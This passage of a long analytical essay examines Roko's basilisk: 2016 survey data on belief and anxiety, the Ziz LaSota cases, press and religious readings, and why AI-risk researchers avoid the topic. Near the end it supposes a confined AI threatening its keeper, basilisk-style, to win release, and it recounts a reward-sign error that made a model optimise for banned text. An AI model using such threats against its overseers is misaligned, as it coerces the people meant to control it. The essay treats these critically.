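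| Yes, for both decision-theory and social reasons | 136 | 9.0% |
| Yes, for decision-theory reasons | 63 | 4.2% |
| Yes, for other reasons | 54 | 3.6% |

Embarrassment was the most common reason. Altogether 199 people, or 13%, thought there was a danger related to decision theory, such as the one Yudkowsky warned about in 2010, that thinking about an AI might give it a motive for blackmail.

The analyst noticed that the share of people who gave only decision-theory reasons (4.2%, or 63 people) was close to the share who thought the argument correct (5.1%, or 75 people). The two groups mostly did not overlap. By the analyst's percentages, only 20 of the 75 believers were among the 63, and another 16 were among the 136 people who gave both reasons. The remaining 163 people who saw a danger in decision theory did not give a plain yes to Roko's argument. This is roughly the position Yudkowsky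 described in 2014, when he said that Roko was wrong but that some other version might be dangerous. In this sample, it was about twice as common as belief in the basilisk.

Oddly, 39 of the 75 believers saw no danger of this kind. A few may have thought that an AI that influences the past would be a good thing. The analyst heard second-hand, from someone in a LessWrong chat channel, that Roko had come to this view, reasoning that people could trade with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as punishments. This hearsay contradicts the regret Roko had expressed in December 2010.

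*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* also includes respondents' written comments. One respondent called the basilisk silly and "mildly off-putting" but thought the forum too useful to abandon because of it. Another complained that people had focused so much on how ridiculous it was that they had stopped thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade.

### How many worried, and for how long

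Far more people had felt anxious about the basilisk than believed in it. When the organisers asked whether respondents had ever felt any sort of anxiety about it, 142 people said yes and another 189 said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Together they made up 20.6% of those who answered. Even if all 75 believers were among these 331 people, the other 256 had felt anxious about an argument they did not call correct without qualification.

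Even a doubter can feel uneasy about a small chance of a very long punishment. But the question would have counted a single second of unease, so the organisers also asked about the longest time people had spent worrying. Of the 1,518 who answered, 714 said they had never worried. The other 804 answered as follows:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of those who had worried |
|---|---|---|
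| A few seconds | 237 | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 21.9% |
| One to three days | 68 | 8.5% |
| A week | 12 | 1.5% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 1.6% |

The published analysis wrongly gives 93.8% as the share of worriers who worried for no more than an hour, because it includes the 714 people who had never worried. The correct figure is 711 out of 804, or 88.4%. About one worrier in nine therefore worried for a day or longer, rather than the one in sixteen that the published figure implies. The fear was still very short for most, and two thirds of the worriers got over it within a minute.

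At the other end, 13 people, fewer than 1% of those who answered, had worried for a month or longer, and four of them answered "years". With numbers this small, a few joke answers could make a large difference, and the lizardman constant applies here as much as it does to the 75.

The answers to the two questions are also hard to reconcile, since only 331 people said they had ever felt anxious, but 804 gave a length of time they had spent worrying. Many people must have counted a minute of thinking about the argument as worry. The shortest answers are probably not evidence of distress, but it is hard to see how anyone who was only briefly interested would report a month of worry.

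When the organisers asked people whether they were currently worrying about the basilisk, 29 (1.8%) said yes, 60 (3.7%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 94.5% said no. The analyst pointed out that this section of the survey repeated "basilisk" and "worry" so often that it might itself have frightened people. Most people still said no, which suggests that the anxiety usually passes.

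### Anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder

Survey respondents with anxiety disorders, and especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. Some critics had suggested that it mainly troubled autistic people. Autistic respondents were also more likely to have felt anxious, but the increase was much smaller. Respondents with schizophrenia were less likely to have felt anxious, though there may have been too few of them for the result to mean much.

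People with OCD have unwanted thoughts that keep returning however hard they try to dismiss them. The basilisk is particularly well suited to becoming one of these thoughts, because its premise is that thinking about it puts you in danger. A person who accepts that premise has a reason to monitor their own thoughts, and repeatedly checking whether they are thinking about the basilisk keeps them thinking about it. Such a reader would have found it hard to follow Yudkowsky's instruction not to think in detail about blackmailing superintelligences.

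The survey cannot show that the basilisk gave anyone a disorder. People with OCD or an anxiety disorder were probably prone to frightening thoughts before they came across it, and some might otherwise have spent the same hours worrying about disease or hell. Their earlier vulnerability matters more to the question of blame than to the people suffering. A vulnerable person who spends a month afraid of an idea has been harmed by it, even if a healthier reader would have dismissed it.

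### Did fear bring in money?

Critics had long suspected that MIRI profited from the basilisk. People who said Roko was right were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were people who had ever worried about the basilisk.

The believers reported giving little, a total of $6,601, or an average of $88 across all 75. That was about 5% of what all respondents gave, in line with the believers' 5% share of the sample. Nearly all of them would face punishment by the standard in Roko's post, which was 100% of disposable income, and they don't seem to have tried very hard to avoid it. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10. The analyst warned that one respondent lying about a large gift could distort all these figures.

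People who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to give money to MIRI and to have read about the basilisk and worried about it, so the doubled rate of giving does not show that fear caused the donations. The analyst favoured this explanation but admitted that he could not test it with the survey, because fear of the basilisk is one form of worry about AI. To separate the two explanations, you would need to compare the donations of otherwise similar people who had and had not come across the argument.

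The analyst considered the more cynical possibility that hearing about the basilisk made people donate without believing in it. MIRI would then get their money, and the AI would have no incentive to torture anybody. But the argument had made MIRI look ridiculous, and the analyst thought MIRI had probably lost more donations than it had gained. The analyst invited anyone who still suspected a plot to produce hard evidence.

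### Who the survey missed

All these figures come from volunteers. The invitation, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), was an open call on the forum that also asked readers to encourage their friends to take part. The organisers asked Scott Alexander to share it with the readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and 64% of the respondents who answered the question were regular readers of that blog, compared with 13% for LessWrong. Someone who had left these communities because the basilisk frightened them would have been unlikely to see the invitation, or to spend 25 minutes on the survey if they did.

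Fewer than half of the 3,083 respondents said whether they thought Roko's argument was correct. The organisers knew from the previous survey that fewer people answer questions near the end and that people skip questions they find difficult. Of those who answered, 5.1% believed the argument. If none of the others did, the share would fall to 2.4% of all respondents, but their views are unknown.

The sample is also ten years old, and in 2016 nobody could hold a long conversation with a computer program that seemed to understand them. People who meet the argument now may find a superintelligence easier to imagine, which might make them more frightened than the 2016 respondents. But they have usually met it through the press or a video instead of a forum where people argue about decision theory, so they have less reason to take its premises seriously and might be less frightened. The 2016 survey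 appears to be the only large one with a full section on the basilisk.

Surveys of AI researchers don't show how many of them expect an AI to use torture as a threat. In the largest, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, 2,778 researchers estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. The worst category was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and the median researcher gave it a probability of 5%. A researcher who feared mass simulated torture would have had to put it in the same category as extinction, so the results don't show how many researchers expect something worse than extinction.

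### Nightmares and lasting fear

The earliest report of harm is in Roko's own post, which mentions nightmares at the Singularity Institute. These came before the post, so reading it cannot have caused them. The person who had them must have heard the idea at the institute or worked it out. When Yudkowsky wrote of psychological damage to readers, he gave no names or details, and nobody outside the institute could find out how many people he meant or what had happened to them.

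Anonymity is reasonable in cases like these, but it makes them hard to use as evidence. Nightmares are common, and a person who works all day on the possible end of the world could easily have them for that reason alone. The only evidence linking these nightmares to the idea is Roko's word and the fact that Yudkowsky, who knew the people involved, took them seriously.

Some forum users have described their own lasting fear of the basilisk, and one says it keeps them from working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. First-hand accounts like this are better evidence than Roko's remark because the writer knows what they are afraid of. The fear is also so specific that it could hardly have come from anywhere else, since nobody who hadn't encountered some version of the argument would worry that an AI might punish them for having known about it.

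An account like this can show that the basilisk sometimes causes lasting fear, but not how often, because people who quickly forgot the argument do not write about it. It also cannot show how the same person would have felt if they had never read the argument. For example, someone kept from alignment work by this fear might otherwise have been kept from it by a different fear.

The case also counts against the argument, because the threat was supposed to bring in more help, and instead AI safety lost someone who wanted to work on it. If such reactions were common, a rational AI would prefer that nobody had thought of making threats on its behalf.

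In the survey, 13 people worried for a month or longer, which suggests that the forum users who describe lasting fear belong to a small minority. But if a million people have read about the basilisk, and only one in a thousand worried for that long, a far lower rate than in the survey, that would still be a thousand people. This would explain how most LessWrong users could be unworried by the argument while RationalWiki's editors kept getting emails from frightened readers.

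### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described a different fear in an October 2021 LessWrong post about her time at and around the institute. She had a psychotic break in 2017. She wrote that her job had required her to think seriously about unlikely scenarios, including one in which somebody causes a future AI to torture astronomical numbers of people (an "s-risk", or suffering risk). Her colleagues considered this scenario improbable but bad enough to affect their decisions.

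During the break, Taylor imagined that she was creating hell herself, and she saw this as a natural extension of how she had been thinking at work. She was afraid of being responsible, whereas Roko's donor is afraid of becoming a victim, so her fear didn't require an AI that threatened her or wanted anything from her. The objections to the basilisk would therefore not have helped her, because even a proof that a superintelligence gains nothing by carrying out a threat doesn't rule out somebody building one that causes terrible suffering by accident or out of malice.

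Taylor's post drew hundreds of comments. Scott Alexander replied that she had left out important context. He thought a separate social circle she had belonged to had more to do with the breakdowns she described than MIRI did. Taylor disputed parts of his account. They disagreed about which of several influences had done the damage, and one person's history cannot settle that because the influences were all present together. Taylor knows best what she was thinking, but she cannot know what would have happened in 2017 if she had had a different job or different friends.

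Her account is good evidence that thinking about AI and torture could become part of a MIRI researcher's psychosis, but much weaker evidence that such thinking caused it. The account has little to do with belief in Roko's argument.

### Ziz LaSota and the unfriendly AIs

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. She is now the best-known person writers connect with the basilisk, because police and prosecutors have linked people around her to six violent deaths.

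LaSota feared almost the reverse of Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. In Roko's scenario, the AI tortures people for helping too little.

LaSota in effect took seriously the rival AI that critics of the basilisk raise as an objection. The objection is meant to show that you have no reason to act either way, but it gives someone who is already frightened a second thing to fear. She also defied her imagined torturers by continuing to try to save the world as she understood it.

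The people around her don't call themselves "Zizians", the name outsiders gave them, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group. They combined veganism and anarchism with ideas from LessWrong, and believed that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. Their own interpretation of timeless decision theory required uncompromising resistance to blackmail and to anything else they considered a serious wrong.

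That reading links the decision theory to violence more plausibly than fear of punishment does. Someone who applied functional decision theory's rule for blackmailers to landlords and police officers might escalate a quarrel that others would drop. But Yudkowsky and Soares's rule is to refuse a blackmailer's demands, not to attack anybody, and resisting every perceived wrong regardless of the consequences goes far beyond it.

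There are also many other possible explanations. Members practised a form of sleep deprivation that they believed would free their minds. They lived on boats and later in trucks, and cut off old friends. They had also fallen out with MIRI and with the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected training organisation that stopped inviting LaSota to its events. The motives that prosecutors allege are mostly ordinary. Nobody can separate the effect of one frightening idea from the effects of these other factors.

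### What prosecutors allege and what courts have decided

By mid-November 2026, no court had convicted anyone in any of the six deaths. In February, The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) counted seven members in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. Pennsylvania prosecutors have since filed their most serious charges so far. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) reports that a 33-year-old member is charged with the first-degree murder of her parents, and that the prosecutor does not think she acted alone. The Banner adds that she also faces burglary and conspiracy charges and has denied killing her parents.

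| Who died | What prosecutors allege | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the group, in Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot her in self-defence. Two of them are charged with her murder because the attack led to her death. | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, at home in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter murdered them, with help from others. | Charges filed in June 2026 |
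| Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, January 2025 | A member killed him to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack. | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member of the group, in Vermont, January 2025 | The member's companion opened fire on agents during a traffic stop, and an agent shot back. | Not-guilty plea, with a pretrial hearing in September 2026 |

Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty for the companion in the Vermont case, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*.

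Prosecutors' account of what happened to Lind makes sense without any reference to a superintelligence. He had sued the group for unpaid rent before the first attack, and he was going to be a witness when he died. The person accused of killing him dictated a letter from jail addressed to Yudkowsky, claiming to be a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, on the grounds that crime should not earn anyone an audience. The letter is evidence of where the accused once got some of their ideas, but it does not show that those ideas led to the killing.

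The woman accused of killing her parents has filed pages of handwritten complaints in a separate case in Maryland. According to The Independent, she accuses police and prosecutors of lying and blames the Vermont shooting on a culture of impunity among federal agents. She is trying to have her charges dismissed, so her claims are poor evidence of what happened, but they show which grievances she chose to put forward.

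Moise (2026) notes in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that LaSota herself is not charged with any of the killings. Police arrested her in February 2025 with two others who were living in trucks on a stranger's land in Maryland. The state charged all three with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that her state case was suspended in August 2026. His article is openly hostile to the group.

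She still faces a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice. She has pleaded not guilty and could go to prison for up to 15 years. In March 2026 her lawyer questioned whether she was fit to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation. At a hearing on 12 November, the judge warned her that dismissing her lawyer would be a big mistake, but she did so anyway. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she will represent herself. The jury will have to decide whether she had a gun while a fugitive, and it can do that without hearing what she once believed about unfriendly AIs.

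## How journalists, critics and scholars of religion describe it

Many people first read about Roko's basilisk in an article for readers who knew nothing about decision theory. Such articles usually make claims about what Roko wanted, what Yudkowsky believed or what LessWrong users believed. The record from 2010 to 2016 is good enough to check all three kinds of claim.

### What Roko wanted

In a July 2014 Slate article, David Auerbach called the basilisk "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". He described a somewhat malevolent AI that punishes people for not helping to create it, so readers have to choose between helping and suffering. Roko's AI, however, was benevolent, and Roko wanted people not to build it.

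Later writers have made the same mistake. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko takes the moral to be that people should work to create the AI, in case it punishes them or their descendants. A Croatian tabloid version, 24sata's *Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, does make the AI benevolent, but it calls the threat logically inevitable and tells readers that they became targets by reading about it. It also borrows from Armstrong's confined AI, warning readers that they cannot be sure they are not already in the simulation.

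Journalists prefer this version, presumably because anyone can feel threatened by a future AI without further explanation. To follow Roko's conclusion, readers would first need to know what CEV is and why Yudkowsky proposed it.

Auerbach also tried to explain the decision theory. He told readers to take only box B in Newcomb's problem even if the alien running the game opens it and shows them that it is empty, because they might be inside the simulation that the alien's computer used to make its prediction. In *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, a LessWrong thread about the Slate piece, one user praised him for an explanation that a grandmother could follow. Another objected that a predictor doesn't have to simulate anybody and that, even if it did, showing a simulated player an empty box would reveal little about a real player who had not yet seen inside. A third compared the explanation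 to high-school chemistry, in which every statement is slightly false but nobody is trying to mislead the students.

That seems about right for a general magazine, though the error affects the basilisk by making timeless decision theory seem to depend on doubting whether you are real. Unlike Armstrong's threat, Roko's doesn't depend on that doubt.

### What Yudkowsky believed

According to a 2014 Slate article, Yudkowsky said that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. West Coast Stat Views reproduced a passage repeating this in July 2026.

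The record is less dramatic. The reports of nightmares come from a sentence Roko wrote about one person at the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky quoted it at the top of his reply, so it is easy to mistake for his own. A LessWrong user made this mistake in 2015, until someone pointed out that the sentence used "ve", a gender-neutral pronoun Roko had chosen to protect the person's identity. Yudkowsky wrote separately of psychological damage to readers, but he didn't mention a breakdown in either of his notices.

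The Conversation explains Yudkowsky's anger better, attributing it partly to the possibility of a superintelligence blackmailing people. Freethought Blogs is better still, because it gives the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2014, which agree with much of what he wrote in 2010.

The same author rejects the theory that the basilisk was a fundraising trick, because Yudkowsky would then have promoted it instead of banning it. Some people have suspected that the ban was meant as promotion. A newcomer to LessWrong argued in 2015 that a smart person must have known that censorship would attract attention, and that the forum had gained traffic from the affair. Someone replied that successful secret plots are rare, whereas angry people in a hurry make bad decisions all the time. Explaining the ban by anger and haste assumes far less planning and fits the tone of the first notice.

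IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* describes the argument as "briefly banned", but the ban lasted five years. The length matters in judging Yudkowsky, because a ban of a few days would suggest that he had panicked and then reconsidered.

### What LessWrong users believed

Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk, and wrote that some very influential and wealthy scientists and "techies" believed what he was about to describe. He suggested that belief in it might be a "referendum on autism". He didn't say how many believers there were, and in 2014 nobody had counted them.

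One user in the Slate thread guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, and that more avoided the subject just in case, because Yudkowsky had reacted so strongly. The 2016 survey found more believers, but they were only about one in twenty respondents. LessWrong's page, *Roko's basilisk*, describes the argument as "broadly rejected". The forum has an interest in saying so, but the survey supports the claim.

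Another user thought that LessWrong stood out mainly for being "unusually accommodating of people who worry about the basilisk". On this view, most users were not afraid but put up with rules meant to protect those who were. This explains the ban without assuming that everyone was frightened, though an outsider who saw only the ban could easily have drawn Auerbach's conclusion.

Burneko calls the basilisk popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". It is popular in the sense that they know of it and argue about it. The most famous celebrity coverage also shows only that people know of the idea, since they can enjoy a pun on its name without fearing a future AI. In 2018, the press reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had got together over the pun, which Grimes had already used for a character in a 2015 music video, a Marie Antoinette figure called Rococo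 Basilisk.

World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko’s basilisk* (2025) claims in its title that Thiel, an investor who gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, embraced the idea. It attributes the attraction to a loss of faith. People who can no longer believe in a supernatural God might believe in "a god we can build", one that has all the answers and may save them from death. This is a plausible account of why someone would want a superintelligence, but it doesn't explain why they would believe that it will torture people who failed to help.

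The science writer Tom Chivers did more than most journalists to find out what the community thought, interviewing many of its leading figures in person for *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called the book a triumph, and an insider who knew many of the people in it wrote in *Book review* that it was a sympathetic portrayal by a "quasi-outsider". But Chivers's account of the threat is more elaborate than Roko's quoted words. His interviews are also limited as evidence, because leading figures who agree to be interviewed are not typical of a forum's readers, and Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype.

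LessWrong users had their own complaints about the press. One, who had often been interviewed about Bitcoin, had tried to interest reporters in the forum, and several seemed keen, but no stories resulted. Another pointed out that an article calling LessWrong a cult was certain to start a long debate on LessWrong, which is good for a website that sells advertising. These users had just been mocked, but they were describing a real bias. The public came to know LessWrong, which had thousands of posts, for one that its founder had deleted.

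### Reading the basilisk as religion

Auerbach wrote that the singularity and the basilisk together bring about "the equivalent of God itself". Some users of the forum had also compared Roko's argument to Pascal's wager, and some had joked that they first heard it in Sunday school.

The anthropologist Beth Singler took the comparison further in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), published in the journal *Implicit Religion*. The journal's founder, the Anglican priest Edward Bailey, used the term "implicit religion" for commitments that organise people's lives as a religion does, whether or not they consider themselves religious. He looked for it in ordinary places, including an English pub.

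Singler draws on Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, his later comments, the LessWrong and RationalWiki pages on the basilisk, and press coverage, including Auerbach's article. She also cites a Reddit forum about the basilisk, where people posted ways to defeat it. One poster recommended a mirror, which kills the creature in legend, and another thought the argument had left out empathy.

She argues that the basilisk draws on older religious arguments, and that people who expect the singularity to be a being with a will of its own show a form of implicit religion. She is most interested in how this contrasts with the community's description of itself. Its members want to perfect human rationality, which they see as opposed to religion, and some mock "Goddists". Yet their most notorious thought experiment has an all-powerful judge, a hell and a duty to give.

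The resemblance is real but incomplete. As Freethought Blogs points out, Pascal's wager applies to everyone, while the basilisk threatens only those who know about it. LessWrong users mostly use "the singularity" to mean an event in which technology suddenly accelerates, so calling it a being attributes to them a belief that many would not recognise. Roko did imagine a being with a will, but as one possible result of that event.

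Singler returned to the basilisk in a later article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. She compared LessWrong, her example of "existential despair", with a British transhumanist conference, her example of "existential hope". The conference drew about 60 people, mostly young men. One speaker told them they had an ethical duty to eliminate suffering and should do more than write journal articles. Singler thought the organisers' search for a single foundation for ethics sounded rather like theology. When she put this to them, they strongly denied it.

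In the same article she proposes an "anthropology of anxiety", which means recording what people are afraid of, what form the fear takes and which stories have influenced it. She explains the fear of AI by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as "matter out of place". For Singler, an AI is frightening because it is "mind out of place", a mind where people do not expect to find one. Roko's AI is a particularly clear case because it seems to act on people now, although it does not exist yet.

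At the conference, Singler could ask people questions. Online she mostly "lurked", reading without joining in, and she kept contributors anonymous except for Yudkowsky. Such reading provides good evidence of what people said in public, which words and comparisons they used, and how a story changed as it moved between websites. The Sunday school jokes, for example, show that insiders could arrive at the religious reading themselves.

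Online posts show what people wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people believed it, because silent readers leave nothing to study. A researcher who only reads the posts also can't ask the writers whether they were serious. Singler cites a Twitter user who wrote in June 2018 that they would choose not to have children if every child born from then on were going to suffer at the hands of an AI like Roko's. She takes this as a sign that the basilisk can affect people's life decisions. But the user was answering a hypothetical question, and someone who thought such an AI impossible could sensibly give the same answer.

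Her *Zygon* article also repeats the journalists' mistake about Roko. Her conclusion uses LessWrong as the example of people who respond to an AI apocalypse by working to create the being that threatens them. But Roko wanted to prevent its creation, and most users dismissed the threat.

This weakens her account of what LessWrong users did more than her account of the story's religious features. But those features don't show whether the users were a religious community. Bailey's concept is broad enough that scholars can use it to find something religious in a pub, so it would be surprising if they found nothing religious on a forum whose members hoped to defeat death.

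### Believing the premises but not the conclusion

The Freethought Blogs post concedes that LessWrong users did not necessarily believe in the basilisk, but adds that "they did believe all of its premises". This is a better criticism than Auerbach's because it doesn't depend on anyone having believed in the basilisk, so the survey doesn't refute it.

Roko combined ideas that LessWrong users were already discussing and arrived at the scenario of a machine that tortures charitable donors. Someone with more ordinary beliefs could not have written the post and would have had no reason to delete it. One critic on LessWrong observed that atheists in general have no trouble with basilisks and laugh when you describe one. An outsider might reasonably wonder what else a set of beliefs could justify if it makes a threat like this worth discussing.

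A user in the Slate thread had a similar worry, that LessWrong's readers would remember only the arithmetic of saving lives. The site told them to "shut up and multiply", meaning that they should trust this arithmetic even when the result feels wrong. It also told them that someone who knowingly saves one life instead of two is as damned as a murderer. But Yudkowsky also wrote that humans should not let the ends justify the means, and that he would sooner doubt his own idea of rationality than pay Pascal's mugger.

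A defender of LessWrong could reply that people who reject a conclusion have usually rejected one of its premises too. Philosophers often show that attractive ideas lead to an unacceptable conclusion, and the usual response is to look for the faulty idea. Roko was doing this when he turned against CEV. Nobody assumes that readers who accept Elga's principle about duplicates would therefore surrender to a kidnapper.

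LessWrong users also attacked one particular premise almost at once, that the AI would gain something by carrying out the punishment, so the phrase "all of its premises" is too strong.

Some of the premises work against each other, as a commenter on the Freethought Blogs post noticed. The AI threatens people so that it will be built sooner, because people it could have saved die every day. But if it can simulate the dead accurately enough to punish them, it can bring everyone else back in the same way. Nobody who dies before it arrives is then lost for good, and it has no reason to threaten anyone. If it can't simulate the dead accurately, it will only be torturing a stranger with your name. Roko could answer that without more donations the AI might never arrive, in which case nobody would come back. That answer works for the version in his own post, but not for the popular one, which is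 about delay.

I think the basilisk supports the critics' case, but less than they claim. It shows which ideas LessWrong users considered worth arguing about, and some of those ideas are very strange. But the users' rejection of Roko's conclusion is at least weak evidence that they could tell when an argument had gone wrong. Critics who reject timeless decision theory, or the idea that a simulation of you would be you, still have to argue against those ideas directly.

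### Using the basilisk against concern about AI

Other critics use the basilisk to discredit concern about AI risk in general. In the passage that West Coast Stat Views reproduced in July 2026, the writer offers it as an example of "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". The writer admits that some people who expect an AI catastrophe reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks the story still shows what powers they attribute to a superintelligence.

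Roko's AI rules the world and may be able to reconstruct the minds of the dead, but an AI could kill people without such powers. Concern about AI also predates the basilisk, so the basilisk cannot be its foundation. In 1965, 45 years before Roko's post, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines more intelligent than any human, and he thought people might lose control of them for reasons unrelated to simulated torture.

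Burneko made his argument in Defector in September 2026, after two Anthropic employees had posted that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had quit. The other put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Burneko finds the prediction laughable, but he mainly objects that most people who make it keep building AI. He thinks they want the public to stop asking whether anyone should build it and to ask only how.

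He sees the same trick in the basilisk, which presents a future AI as inevitable so that people adapt to it and forget they could decide together not to build it. This is a very good criticism of the popular version. An AI that punishes people for not helping can exist only if enough people help, and each of them helps because they expect the others to. A researcher who builds a dangerous technology because somebody else would build it anyway reasons in much the same way.

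But Burneko's complaint is aimed at the wrong people. Roko also thought that people should refuse to build the AI he described, and Yudkowsky has spent recent years calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The complaint does apply to people who warn about extinction and keep working on AI, but it doesn't depend on anything Roko wrote, and it doesn't show whether their estimate of the danger is right.

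Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. A company may well benefit from making its product sound powerful, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI. But the concern cannot have started as industry marketing, because Good and LessWrong's early users were writing about it long before there was much of an industry.

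Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, asks whether the public should trust people from the rationalist community on AI. He tells the community's history in religious terms, with a prophet, apostles and a gospel, and accuses the community of nurturing "salvation stories", abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. A group's history is relevant if its former members are asking for influence over policy, but less relevant to claims that outsiders can check for themselves, such as the result of a published experiment.

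Some of this criticism also comes from inside the rationalist community. The encyclopaedia entry *Roko's basilisk* quotes Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, on the beliefs of the group around Ziz LaSota. She called the idea that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Salamon is worried about how such a belief affects the people who hold it, and she could be right even if AI is as dangerous as they think.

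## Why researchers keep their distance, in their own words and work

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. The AI they describe does not aim to punish people, and their argument does not depend on simulated copies or acausal blackmail.

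People who work on AI risk have several reasons for leaving the basilisk alone. The simplest is that they think the argument fails. Yudkowsky said so in 2014, arguing mainly that an AI would do better to bluff. But philosophers often discuss failed arguments, and Pascal's wager still appears in textbooks after three and a half centuries of criticism, so there must be other reasons.

### An AI that does not care

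Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs would rearrange the world for their own purposes and that people would die as a side effect. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, writing that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but could find another use for your atoms. Tom Chivers took the title of his book from this remark.

On this view, an AI is much more likely to kill people than to torture them. An AI with the goal of covering the planet with computers and solar panels would kill people by using the land and sunlight they need, whether or not it aimed to harm them. To torture them, it would have to keep them alive or simulate them, and spend resources on hurting them. Very few goals would give it a reason to do that.

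In *How likely is it that AI will torture us until the end*, a frightened LessWrong reader wondered whether an AI might be malicious or use people as a source of energy, or whether one that wanted only paperclips might torture people to blackmail a benevolent AI. Since nobody could rule out these possibilities with certainty, the writer thought there was some chance that building a superintelligence would lead to an eternal hell.

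People would make a poor source of energy because they consume more energy in food than anyone could get back from them. Someone trying to reassure a worried writer thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to torture people on a whim because doing so would make little sense, but agreed that the chance of vast suffering was higher than one in millions. The argument that torture makes little sense is a good answer to the fear of a spiteful AI, but it doesn't address blackmail, where the torture would have a purpose.

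An AI could also cause suffering because its designers partly succeeded. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that keeping humans alive is a much simpler goal than making their lives good. An AI that pursued only the simpler goal might keep humans alive in unbearable conditions, and one that cared only about control might keep them as a resource. Either would be as indifferent to its victims as the AI in Soares's account, so indifference alone doesn't rule out a future worse than extinction.

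A small accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows another way this could happen. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

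The same mistake, a stray minus sign, would be far worse in a superintelligence whose goal described in detail what people value. An AI with a goal unrelated to people might kill everyone, but a flipped sign would not give it the goal of hurting them. Yudkowsky has advised designers to stay well away from any design that a single error could turn into something worse than extinction. He therefore takes extreme suffering seriously as a possible engineering failure, which is a different scenario from an AI punishing people who kept their money in 2010.

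### The effect on readers

In 2010, Yudkowsky gave readers' nightmares as one reason for deleting Roko's post. By 2014 he had a general rule that experts on information hazards should never discuss them, as a matter of professional ethics. While explaining, with some admitted reluctance, why the basilisk fails, he wrote that experts should not even explain why a dangerous-sounding idea fails, in case somebody else sees how to repair it.

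If experts follow the rule and stay silent about every idea of this kind, a frightened reader can't tell whether they consider the basilisk dangerous or just silly.

In his paper on information hazards, Nick Bostrom suggested that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. This avoids the attention that deleting posts or shouting at people would draw to the idea. It would probably have served LessWrong better in 2010, though it does little for readers who are already afraid.

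One LessWrong user argued in 2015 that knowing about the basilisk was useful because a confined AI might use a similar threat on its keeper. A keeper hearing such a threat for the first time might panic and release the AI. The user believed this had happened in at least one AI-box experiment, but gave no source. Another user suggested that a confined AI might instead claim to be the only thing that could protect humanity from the basilisk.

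Preparing people for such tricks makes sense, but few people will ever guard a dangerous AI, and their employer could brief them privately. The argument is much weaker for telling the general public, most of whom will never meet an AI with a reason to try this.

AI designers are another exception to Yudkowsky's view that nobody could benefit from ideas like Roko's, because they have to think about how an AI should use and respond to threats, even if Roko's scenario is impossible.

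Another user in the 2015 thread observed that tedium keeps people away from much dangerous knowledge. The recipe for a nerve gas might be on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook, in language that makes sense only to someone who has read the rest. Tedium also keeps people away from most academic work on threats by AI systems.

### Weirdness points

Some researchers avoid strange subjects because they want scientists and officials to listen to them. The best-known statement of this concern is Peter Wildeford's *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014), which he wrote under the name Peter Hurford while he was an active member of the effective altruism movement.

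Wildeford argued that people take weird opinions less seriously, and that one odd belief makes them doubt your other beliefs, so there is a limit to how much weirdness they will accept from you. If you try to persuade your friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, support open borders, and arrange to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival, they will probably resist all of it. Wildeford expected you to do better if you chose one of these causes and were conventional in other ways, including how you dressed. He admitted that he lacked strong evidence for this. A reader pointed out that social psychologists already had a similar idea, called idiosyncrasy credits.

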